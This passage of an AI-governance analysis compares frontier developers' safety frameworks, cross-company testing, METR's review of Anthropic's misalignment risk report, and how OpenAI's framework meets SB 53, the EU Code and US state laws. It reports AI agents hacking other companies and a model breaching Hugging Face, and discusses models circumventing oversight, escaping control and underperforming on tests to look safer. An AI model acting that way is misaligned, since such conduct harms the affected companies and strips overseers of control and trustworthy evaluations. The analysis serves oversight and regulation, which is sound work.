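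In this situation, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did, partly in response to another unreleased model's breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and tightened security and monitoring. Some work on Astra continued under the new rules, but much of it stayed paused. These were substantial steps, but it is hard to say whether they amounted to the required halt, because OpenAI had left the Critical standard for itself to write later. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework.

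Anthropic's and OpenAI's speed thresholds for automated AI research look comparable but aren't quite. Suppose AI tools let a company make in under seven weeks the progress that took 20 weeks in 2024, which is three times the old pace. That would meet Anthropic's threshold if the old pace was the fastest the company had sustained without much help from AI, automation was plausibly the cause, and further acceleration looked likely. OpenAI's threshold requires the same progress in four weeks, or five times the old pace, sustained for several months. Anthropic also decided in July 2026 that its threshold would not be crossed if AI did much of the work but overall progress stayed constant because other things had slowed down. A company could therefore depend heavily on its models for research without reaching the speed threshold.

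### Scores for twelve frameworks

The most detailed comparison so far is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance.

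Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. These scores measure companies' written commitments, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. The benchmark is also demanding, and it follows an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the study. Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

The more useful number for judging equivalence is 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best practice among the twelve for each criterion. Suppose one company has excellent internal audit and no chief risk officer, while another has the reverse. Each scores 50% on those two criteria, but a company that copied both would score 100%. If the frameworks mostly addressed the same criteria, with some companies doing more on each, the combined score would be close to Anthropic's 34%. The other 20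 percentage points come from commitments that at least one competitor has made and Anthropic has either not made or made less fully.

Two frameworks with similar total scores may therefore have little in common, for the same reason that a crosswalk's coverage percentage can mislead. The gap between the combined score and the median was widest in governance, at 75% versus 20%. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

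All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on stating how much risk the developer would accept. They used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. An importing country can hold an exporter to the importer's own declared level of protection, even a loosely worded one, but most of these frameworks declare no level to compare.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner institutions, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing five companies' frameworks with general risk management standards, such as ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894. In those standards, risk combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. The companies' frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, but often don't explain why a threshold lies where it does or how a test result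 translates into severity and likelihood.

Without that link, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's "High" and Google DeepMind's "critical capability level" stand for the same amount of risk. The companies don't even agree on what counts as a disaster. OpenAI's framework is concerned with harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, far above the 50 people or $1 billion in SB 53. Anthropic refers to existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. (For its legal duties, OpenAI keeps a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, with risk tiers of its own.)

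Ziosi and colleagues don't think the standards are better in every respect. ISO reviews its standards only every five years, and the general ones contain little on having outside experts attack a model's safeguards or on reporting serious incidents, both of which appear in some frameworks. The memo recommends combining the standards with the frameworks. It is not fully independent support for the SaferAI study, since Campos worked on both, and two more people who wrote the memo, including Gealy, are from SaferAI or work closely with its risk management method.

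### Testing the same model twice

Perhaps the thresholds matter less if regulators can use each other's test results. A regulator could take another country's measurements, ignore that country's conclusion and apply its own threshold. Mutual recognition works roughly this way for radio equipment, where the Ohio laboratory tests against European rules. But for AI, this would work only if two competent testers got about the same result from the same model.

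A test's result depends on many choices by the tester. Suppose a model solves a difficult hacking task on 10% of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will usually report a failure, while one who allows ten will see at least one success about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), if the attempts are independent. Testers also decide how long the model may work, which tools it gets and whether to use a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI aims to test a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, and still regards the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in the real world. METR found a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in only seven of the twelve frameworks.

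Governments' AI institutes have begun to test models together. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes, members of a new international network, reported on a joint trial of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that tested its general academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its command of several languages. One of the main lessons was that small differences in method could affect the results, even on such ordinary subjects. A later exercise, in July 2025, involved more countries and examined risks from AI agents, including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The purpose was to improve testing methods. The institutes did not certify any model or agree to accept one another's findings.

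In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as its own models, or better, but was worried by how readily GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse. OpenAI tested how often Anthropic's models made up facts when they couldn't search the web, and found that they declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions.

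Two testers can read the same transcripts and prefer different models, depending on how they treat refusals to answer. Suppose two imaginary models are each asked 100 questions. The first declines 70, gets 20 right and 10 wrong. The second declines 5, gets 55 right and 40 wrong. A tester who counts correct answers would prefer the second model, while one who counts errors would prefer the first. Each company had also developed its tests mostly on its own models, which may have made the tests better at finding faults the company already knew about. Both companies warned against reading the results as an exact comparison.

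The exercise was still worth doing, because a company that tests only its own models has no way to notice that its tests are unusual, and few outsiders have as much experience as another developer in looking for bad behaviour in a model. But OpenAI and Anthropic mainly tested how models behave. They did not test whether a model had crossed either company's threshold for biological weapons, so the results could not have replaced the tests their frameworks require.

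For now, accepting another tester's results is easiest to justify when the acceptance is narrow. If Britain's institute reports the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and all the scores on a particular hacking test, another institute could reasonably use those scores instead of repeating the test, much as an importer might use an exporter's bacteria counts. It could not reasonably adopt a one-line finding that the model is "below the threshold".

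It would also help if the same people looked inside several companies. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) that METR and three other organisations were starting to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. METR had already reviewed Anthropic's work.

### When METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR assessed this conclusion in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right.

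METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

It is reasonable to argue that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited, but the argument weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic expects the case for safety to rest heavily on such limits at first, while the danger is merely plausible, and to need monitoring and evidence about a model's motives later. If a model has done no harm because it lacked the ability, its record is little evidence that the same safeguards would stop a more capable one. A regulator that read METR's review as approval of Anthropic's safeguards, and then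 accepted them for a stronger model, would be relying on a conclusion METR did not reach.

The review also shows how much an assessor's access can matter. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone comparing two companies' published reports would not have known this, and might have ranked Anthropic's monitoring above that of a company that had published more of its own failures.

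Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR see material that counted against the company. Its policy requires that outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company and be free to publish their criticisms, apart from confidential details. But the policy requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and also leaves out information a safety researcher would consider important, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Otherwise, Anthropic can approve its own report. METR's verdict also came about three months after the date it applied to, while Anthropic publishes a new risk report every three to six months.

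### The case for leaving the frameworks different

It would be premature for all developers to adopt the same thresholds now, because nobody yet knows where the right ones lie, and several of the early ones turned out badly. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In 2024 the company decided that the level of ability it had set did not justify those safeguards, and made it a trigger for further tests instead. It has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026 alone, and admits that the idea has "proven difficult to operationalize". If a law had imposed the first versions of these thresholds on every developer, they might all still be using them.

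The companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly inspired its own criteria for choosing which risks to track. Closely aligned rules can share the same flaw, as in aviation, where the American and European rules on modified aircraft both had the gap that affected the 737 MAX.

This is a good argument against uniform thresholds but a poor one for treating different thresholds as equivalent, because the benefit comes from their differences. It also assumes that someone can find out which version works better, and the companies' experience alone won't show that. Catastrophic misuse is rare, so a company with a lax threshold and one with a strict threshold will probably both have clean records for years. Companies also don't always change their frameworks because they have learned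 something. Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened their commitments without clearly justifying it.

A shared measurement would help more than a shared threshold. Developers could all report, for instance, what percentage of science graduates complete the same harmless laboratory task with their model and what percentage complete it with the tools available in 2021. Each developer could still set its own threshold. If one company released a model at 30% and another held one back at 20%, outsiders would see the difference and could ask both to explain. Anthropic wants countries that regulate frontier AI to harmonise their "standards of evidence" to avoid a race to the bottom.

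If every developer used the same test, they would all miss the risks it failed to detect. A company might also train its models to do well on the test, or to do badly where a low score would make them look safer. The test would also need frequent replacement. Anthropic stopped asking its board to approve tests in advance because the most accurate ones kept changing, and an international committee would be slower than a board to approve new ones.

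## One document for two laws: OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

California and the EU both require developers of the most capable models to have a safety framework, and a company can try to satisfy both with the same text. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a 20-page Frontier Governance Framework, which it presents as both its framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code of Practice.

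OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework stays in force. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older policy "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, and that the new document applies parts of it to specific legal duties.

OpenAI claims that one document satisfies both laws, not that the laws protect equally well. A single document can satisfy even very different laws if it follows the stricter one on every point. For example, if one law requires a review every year and another every six months, a company that promises a review every six months meets both.

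There is no sign of a later version. The *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists only formatting changes to the announcement page up to 10 September. This is weak evidence because the service tracks the web page, not the linked document. But OpenAI has promised to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update.

### What Anthropic and Google did

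Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. In its list of commitments, Anthropic explains that this is its framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore each have one policy for the law and another for their own views on best practice.

Google has no separate compliance document and appears to rely on its Frontier Safety Framework. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's staff tentatively welcomes this and argues that the other two companies did not need separate documents. A second document does make it easier to keep a voluntary policy ahead of the law, but readers then have to work out which one governs a particular decision.

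### What the two laws require

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the internal use of models. The developer decides most of the content, and California can fine it for failing to follow the framework.

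The EU Code sets more of the content itself. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides its safety and security chapter into ten commitments, with detailed measures under each. Following all of them does not conclusively prove that a developer complies with the AI Act.

| | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver |
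| Which risks? | Catastrophic harm from weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or serious crimes, or a model that evades control | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, plus any other systemic risks the developer identifies |
| Thresholds | The developer describes how it sets and assesses them. | The developer sets measurable tiers and leaves a safety margin. |
| Outside testing | The developer describes its approach. | Independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. |
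| Weight security | The developer describes its practices. | The developer names the attackers it defends against and takes the listed measures, or others that achieve the same objectives. |
| Who can read the framework? | Everyone, apart from redactions | The AI Office in full, the public in summary |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

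*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, sets out the thresholds for coverage and the Californian fine. The figure for the European fine comes from WSGR Data Advisor (2026). That fine could reach €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover.

The laws also differ in how anyone would discover a violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test models itself.

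OpenAI's document has different legal roles in California and the EU. In California, it is the framework itself, so the state cannot hold OpenAI to a procedure that the document leaves out. In the EU, it only summarises a framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office without redactions, so a procedure missing from the summary may be in the full text.

### The merged definition of "systemic risk"

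OpenAI uses the term "systemic risk" for both catastrophic risks under California law and systemic risks under EU law. Its definition "includes" foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, such as the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident.

That case is narrower than California's because it mentions only fatalities, whereas SB 53 counts "death or serious injury", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. If a terrorist used a model's help to release a nerve agent that killed 10 people and seriously injured 300, the attack would exceed California's threshold but wouldn't fit OpenAI's example. It would still count as severe harm on any sensible reading, and OpenAI says separately that its term covers catastrophic risks under SB 53. The definition therefore meets California's requirement,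 although careful drafting would have included serious injuries.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths. It includes negative effects on "fundamental rights, or the society as a whole" that can spread at scale. OpenAI's figures are only an example, so they do not exclude such harms, but a reader could easily mistake them for a minimum.

The Code requires developers to address four specified risks and to look for others, such as threats to privacy or the concentration of power. OpenAI meets the first requirement by covering the same four risks, and it copies some of the Code's wording. It mentions "structured processes" for identifying risks, but doesn't say whether it considered any others or why it rejected them, so the public text doesn't show whether it meets the second requirement.

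The definition of loss of control, one of the four, is a good example of how to write for two laws at once. OpenAI takes the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model from the Code, and adds from SB 53 autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The combined definition is broader than either law's.

### Manipulation and the missing tiers

For each of the four specified risks, the Code requires tiers that are based on what a model can do and "are measurable". A developer may use other criteria for some other risks. One of the four is harmful manipulation, which Samwald and colleagues define as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers, for example through personalised deception.

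OpenAI gives three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess it. Manipulation is also missing from OpenAI's list of risks whose probability and severity it currently estimates, although the Code requires such an estimate for every systemic risk a developer identifies.

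The public text does not meet the Code on this point. SB 53 does not cover manipulation, so OpenAI goes further than California requires by including it at all.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is a better remedy than testing before it. This argument has some merit, because the harm from an influence campaign depends on how many accounts its organisers control and whether anyone believes them, and a laboratory test of persuasion measures neither. But monitoring works only after the campaign has begun. If a network of fake accounts starts two weeks before an election and OpenAI takes three weeks to find it, the election will already be over.

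The Code leaves some room for the argument. One of its recitals says that if developers can "demonstrate equal or superior" outcomes by more efficient means, their methods deserve wider adoption. Similarly, the food exporter may use a different treatment if it kills as many bacteria. But the exporter has to supply measurements to show this, and OpenAI's document contains none for manipulation.

The cyber tiers may have a different problem. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI's third and highest tier describes much the same abilities as the "Critical" threshold in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI's model Astra has reached. If Astra is also in the third tier, OpenAI needs a fourth tier to meet the Code's requirement.

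The Frontier Governance Framework covers loss of control more fully than the voluntary Preparedness Framework. It has three tiers based on a model's autonomy and ability to avoid detection, while the Preparedness Framework has no thresholds for a model that sabotages its developer or escapes. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control section exploratory too, but the law seems to have led the company to write down tiers that its own policy had left out.

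### Models in use inside the company

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI applies its processes to models it has released and "in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms".

The California Legislature gave circumvention as one example of an internal risk, but OpenAI's sentence covers only circumvention, and only in some cases, which it does not specify. Suppose an employee persuades an unreleased model to help design a pathogen. SB 53 covers this danger because it comes from internal use, but OpenAI's sentence does not, because the model is following instructions and circumvents nothing.

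Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI says it may approve a model for continued development and internal use "where applicable" if the remaining risk is acceptable. This suggests some internal check exists, but not when it applies.

The text leaves open whether the framework meets California's requirement. OpenAI could reply that SB 53 requires only a description of its approach, and that "in some cases" is a description. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal risk, normally every three months, so the state may know more than the public does. But the statute requires the framework itself to cover the subject, and there isn't a longer Californian version to fill the gap.

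The EU Code requires assessment throughout a model's life, including during development. Developers must run lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points", such as reaching a certain amount of training compute, and explain in their framework why they chose those points. OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run such tests, perhaps when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed. A model could go through months of training and internal use without meeting either condition.

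The danger is real. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) dates the breach of Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model to July, about two months after OpenAI published the document.

### Outside evaluators

The Code requires developers to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". They may skip this if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found no one qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

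OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". This input might come from independent evaluators, but OpenAI also mentions commissioned reports, public research and discussions with specialists. Reading a published paper would fit this description, but it can't replace a month of testing by people with no financial ties to the company.

The weaker wording is probably enough for SB 53, which only requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to using third parties. The public text doesn't show whether the framework also meets the EU's requirement. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California legislators dropped a requirement for annual audits by independent assessors that was in SB 53's vetoed predecessor.

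OpenAI's practice may well be better than its wording, since METR and other outside assessors now work inside the company. But a regulator can't enforce a practice that OpenAI hasn't committed to. If the longer framework in Brussels says that an independent laboratory tests every new model for biological capabilities, and OpenAI skips this for one model, the AI Office could object. California's attorney general would have no violation to act on, because the shorter framework says only that OpenAI "may" use outside testers.

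### Security of the model weights

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it protects unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". OpenAI lists measures including encryption, access controls, monitoring, staff screening and the isolation of running models. This list meets the Californian requirement, which sets no minimum strength for the measures.

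The Code requires developers to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outside groups that are about as capable as ten experienced professionals and have several months, up to €1 million and major hacking infrastructure, but no existing access to the company.

OpenAI names no such attacker. It says its programme is aligned with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and three related standards. The programme is also supported by SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an accountant checks whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. An auditor might confirm that managers reviewed everyone's access rights each quarter, as company policy requires. That is useful, but it does not show whether ten professionals with €1 million could copy the weights.

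The Code accepts international standards only "to the extent they cover" its provisions. A developer that departs from the listed security measures must explain in its report to the AI Office how its alternatives achieve the same objectives. The Code thus has its own procedure for showing equivalence, which an ISO certificate alone would not complete.

As the Code suggests, OpenAI limits how fast anyone can draw data through interfaces to the weights, isolates running models and restricts their outgoing connections. It also mentions requiring several people to approve access to the weights, which isn't on the Code's list. Other measures are less specific than the Code's. The Code calls for a register of every device that stores a copy of the weights and for access reviews at least every six months, while OpenAI mentions no register and promises only "regular" reviews.

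Developers have good reasons to keep security details out of a public document, and the Code allows them to remove such details. But naming the type of attacker would reveal little, and Google's framework does so publicly.

### What only the AI Office can read

Under the Code, a developer must give the AI Office its complete framework within five business days of approving it. It need publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive details. A short public text is therefore not a violation in itself, and the gaps in OpenAI's document differ in how much the longer version could help:

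| Gap in the public text | Could the unpublished framework fill it? |
|---|---|
| No risks beyond the four categories | Yes, if OpenAI lists the others it considered there |
| No tiers for manipulation | Probably not, because OpenAI itself describes the work as unfinished |
| Internal use covered only "in some cases" | For the EU, yes. For California, no, because SB 53 requires a published framework |
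| No commitment to outside evaluators | For the EU, yes |
| No named attackers | Yes |

The public text also lacks two things that the Code requires in the framework itself. One is a forecast of when one of the developer's models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached so far. The other is an outline of the safeguards for each tier; OpenAI describes its safeguards only in general terms. OpenAI may have given both to EU regulators in Brussels without publishing them.

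The Code requires an updated report on a developer's most capable models every six months, unless their "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed" or another exception applies. OpenAI's version of this exception requires only that capabilities have not "materially" changed, leaving out propensities (what a model tends to do) and affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do). Suppose OpenAI connects an existing model to a company's payment system, so that the model can now move money although its capabilities are unchanged. The Code would require an update. OpenAI's six-month rule might not, though OpenAI promises an update elsewhere if a new integration into its own systems materially increases risk. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI shortened the rule for the summary or relaxed it.

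METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives some idea of what OpenAI could have written in a longer framework. METR based it mainly on the Code, wrote it for an imaginary developer, and left some sections as placeholders. METR warns that even this example may not fully follow the Code.

The Future of Life Institute has also mapped leading developers' existing frameworks to the Code. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) covers the Code's measures on decisions and responsibilities, and *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) covers those on safeguards and security. The tables have columns for eight companies but name frameworks for only five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

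This mapping makes the relevant passages easier to find, and it shows that outsiders could compare voluntary policies with the Code before OpenAI and Anthropic wrote separate legal documents. But it only compares texts, and for OpenAI it uses the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, so it cannot show whether the May 2026 document satisfies the Code. Its compilers also had no special access to the unpublished frameworks.

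### What regulators have done since August 2026

When the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, it had already received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them over the previous year, according to the European Commission. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

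Attention then shifted to the incidents involving AI agents. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the incidents as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, and that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

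As far as is publicly known, neither the AI Office nor California has ruled on whether the Frontier Governance Framework is good enough, and the lack of a ruling does not imply approval. Stan reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The AI Office will probably learn more about OpenAI's practices from an investigation into a hack than from a close reading of its framework, but such an investigation may leave subjects such as manipulation unexamined for a long time.

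### The case for one document

A company that trains one model for the whole world has good reason to follow one set of procedures. If OpenAI's staff had to use different definitions of dangerous cyber capability for California and the EU, they would do some work twice and might apply the wrong definition under pressure. A single text also helps outsiders, because an employee who sees colleagues skip a required test can cite the same provision to either regulator.

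Using one document for both laws can extend a protection from one jurisdiction to the other. The Code, unlike SB 53, requires a safety margin when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI has promised "appropriate safety margins" in the document that serves as its Californian framework, and California can fine a developer that fails to comply with its own framework. On a literal reading, California's attorney general can therefore enforce a safety-margin requirement that comes from the European Code.

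The same rule gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to write cautiously. OpenAI could violate California law by breaking any firm promise in the shared text, so "may" is safer than "will", even where the Code uses "will". Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this is why the passage on outside experts is so weak, but a summary written only for the EU would not have carried that risk.

OpenAI also has more than one text: the Preparedness Framework, the public Frontier Governance Framework, and whatever it has given the AI Office. The first two already differ on loss of control, and they could diverge further because OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Responsibility is also split between OpenAI OpCo LLC, for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, for compliance with the Code.

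A single document can still work for both laws. OpenAI's combined definition of loss of control, for example, includes what both require. The company could do the same for internal use and outside testing by adopting the stricter rule in each case.

OpenAI could also publish a table stating whether each of the Code's measures is covered in the public text, covered only in the unpublished framework, or unfinished. The EU already expects something similar from developers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines that suggest these developers provide a "gap analysis" comparing their measures with the Code's. OpenAI's table would not need to reveal security details, and readers could tell whether OpenAI had left something out of the summary or had not done it.

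## US state AI laws that accept compliance with other rules

Nine months before OpenAI published one document for two laws, it asked California to accept either of two things as compliance with its own rules: a signature on a code such as the EU's, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, made the request in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 11 August 2025. OpenAI would have qualified by both routes. It had announced a week before the letter that it would sign the EU Code, and it had agreed to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models, on testing its models for national security risks.

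California, New York and Illinois have since enacted clauses that accept compliance with other rules only if those rules are federal, and a signature alone does not count as compliance.

### OpenAI's reasons and the replies

Lehane wanted to avoid duplicate and inconsistent requirements, which he thought would burden American companies while their Chinese competitors ignored state law. He warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, which critics blame for long reviews and lawsuits over building projects. He also asked the state to exempt smaller developers.

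The similarity between the European and Californian rules supports Lehane's request less than it seems to. If the requirements are nearly the same, a company that already meets one set can meet the other at little extra cost, so it gains little from an exemption. If they differ a lot, the exemption saves the company more, but Californians lose whatever protection the European rules leave out. Lehane's case is strongest where both regimes want the same protection but require different paperwork, such as two reports on the same tests. California could then accept the same report and keep its power to enforce its own law.

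*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a newsletter article written while SB 53 was before the legislature, similarly distinguishes harmonisation from substitution. Regulators that harmonise their rules align definitions and reduce paperwork, but each keeps its own authority. Under substitution, a company that complies with one framework automatically counts as complying with the other, and the article objects that OpenAI wanted this.

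SB 53 includes some harmonisation of this kind. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. It must align them with any federal definition as far as is consistent with the law's purposes.

SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. *The Safe Harbor Trap* points out that a state can enforce all of this without access to classified information. Lehane's best argument was that a state can't easily run tests that need classified information about weapons, but SB 53 does not require California to run such tests.

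The article's other objection, that the EU Code is voluntary, is only half right, because developers can decline to sign the Code but must still obey the underlying AI Act. The more serious problem is that California would have depended on the EU for enforcement. If a developer had signed the Code and then skipped a test it requires, only the AI Office could have acted, because the signature alone would have satisfied state law. If the developer had released a model only in the United States, the EU would have had little reason to examine it, but California would still have had to treat the developer as compliant.

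The federal route was weaker still, because agreements with CAISI are voluntary, cover particular tests and concentrate on national security, and the agency does not have to publish its findings. CSIS reports that by mid-2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to let CAISI evaluate their models before release. Under Lehane's proposal, all five companies could have counted as compliant with California's law without publishing a safety framework.

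### What California enacted instead

Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks after the letter. Its deemed-compliance clause (section 22757.13, reproduced by Counsel Stack) applies only to federal rules, and only to incident reporting. The state therefore cannot use the clause to accept compliance with the EU Code, or to let a federal rule replace the duty to publish a safety framework.

If a developer declares that it will follow a designated federal document and then doesn't, it violates California law. Voluntary federal guidance can therefore become binding. Suppose California designates federal guidance that recommends reporting incidents within 72 hours. A developer declares that it will follow the guidance, then reports an incident ten days after discovering it. The developer has violated California law by missing the 72-hour deadline, even though the guidance is voluntary under federal law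 and the report would have met California's own 15-day limit.

Under California's clause, though, the federal document need not require reports to the state, so a developer could send its reports only to the federal government. The Office of Emergency Services might then not learn of an incident, and the attorney general would struggle to find out whether the developer had reported it on time. The anonymised summary of reviewed incidents that the office must publish each year would also be incomplete.

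A developer may also withdraw its declaration, and SB 53 sets no notice period. In the example above, the developer might try to withdraw on the second day and claim California's 15-day deadline instead. A court might not allow this, and if the federal rule were binding, the federal deadline would still apply. But the Office of Emergency Services should address this in its regulation.

### New York and Illinois

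New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its reporting rules, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), contain nearly the same clause as California's, but they also require a developer that relies on a federal rule to send the state a copy of each report when it sends the original to the federal authorities. New York can therefore see what a developer reported and when, but not what it failed to report.

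Illinois went further in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers have until 2028 to publish frameworks and begin annual independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* explains that, because Illinois requires audits, it will accept a federal rule only if that rule requires them too.

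| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the federal rule match? | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, the handling of catastrophic risk, and independent audits |
| What can it replace? | The section on incident reporting | The duty to report incidents | The whole Act, on a literal reading |
| Must the state designate a federal rule? | No | No | Yes, at least one |
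| Does the state receive the incident reports? | Not necessarily | Yes, as copies | Not necessarily |
| What if the federal rule no longer qualifies? | The state must revoke the designation. | The state must revoke the designation. | The state must issue updated guidance. |

The Illinois clause sets the most demanding test but is the most loosely drafted. A federal rule can qualify without protecting whistleblowers, yet a developer that follows it counts as complying "with this Act", which includes whistleblower protections. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reads the clause more narrowly, as covering only the "corresponding requirements" of state law. That reading is more sensible, and the words "to the extent" in the statute give it some support. Still, a developer accused of punishing a whistleblower could argue that following the federal rule also satisfied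 the Act's whistleblower protections.

Illinois also requires its emergency management agency to designate at least one federal rule, although no federal law yet requires independent audits of frontier developers. The agency could leave the list empty and fail its statutory duty, or it could interpret "substantially equivalent" loosely enough to cover a federal programme with weaker audits. California and New York avoided this problem by writing "may" instead of "shall".

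Illinois also has weaker rules for ending a designation. In California and New York, a developer's deemed compliance ends when the state revokes the designation. The Illinois statute mentions only one way for deemed compliance to end, which is for the developer to withdraw its own declaration. The agency could argue that a rule is no longer "designated" once its updated guidance no longer lists it, but the legislature could easily have written that into the statute.

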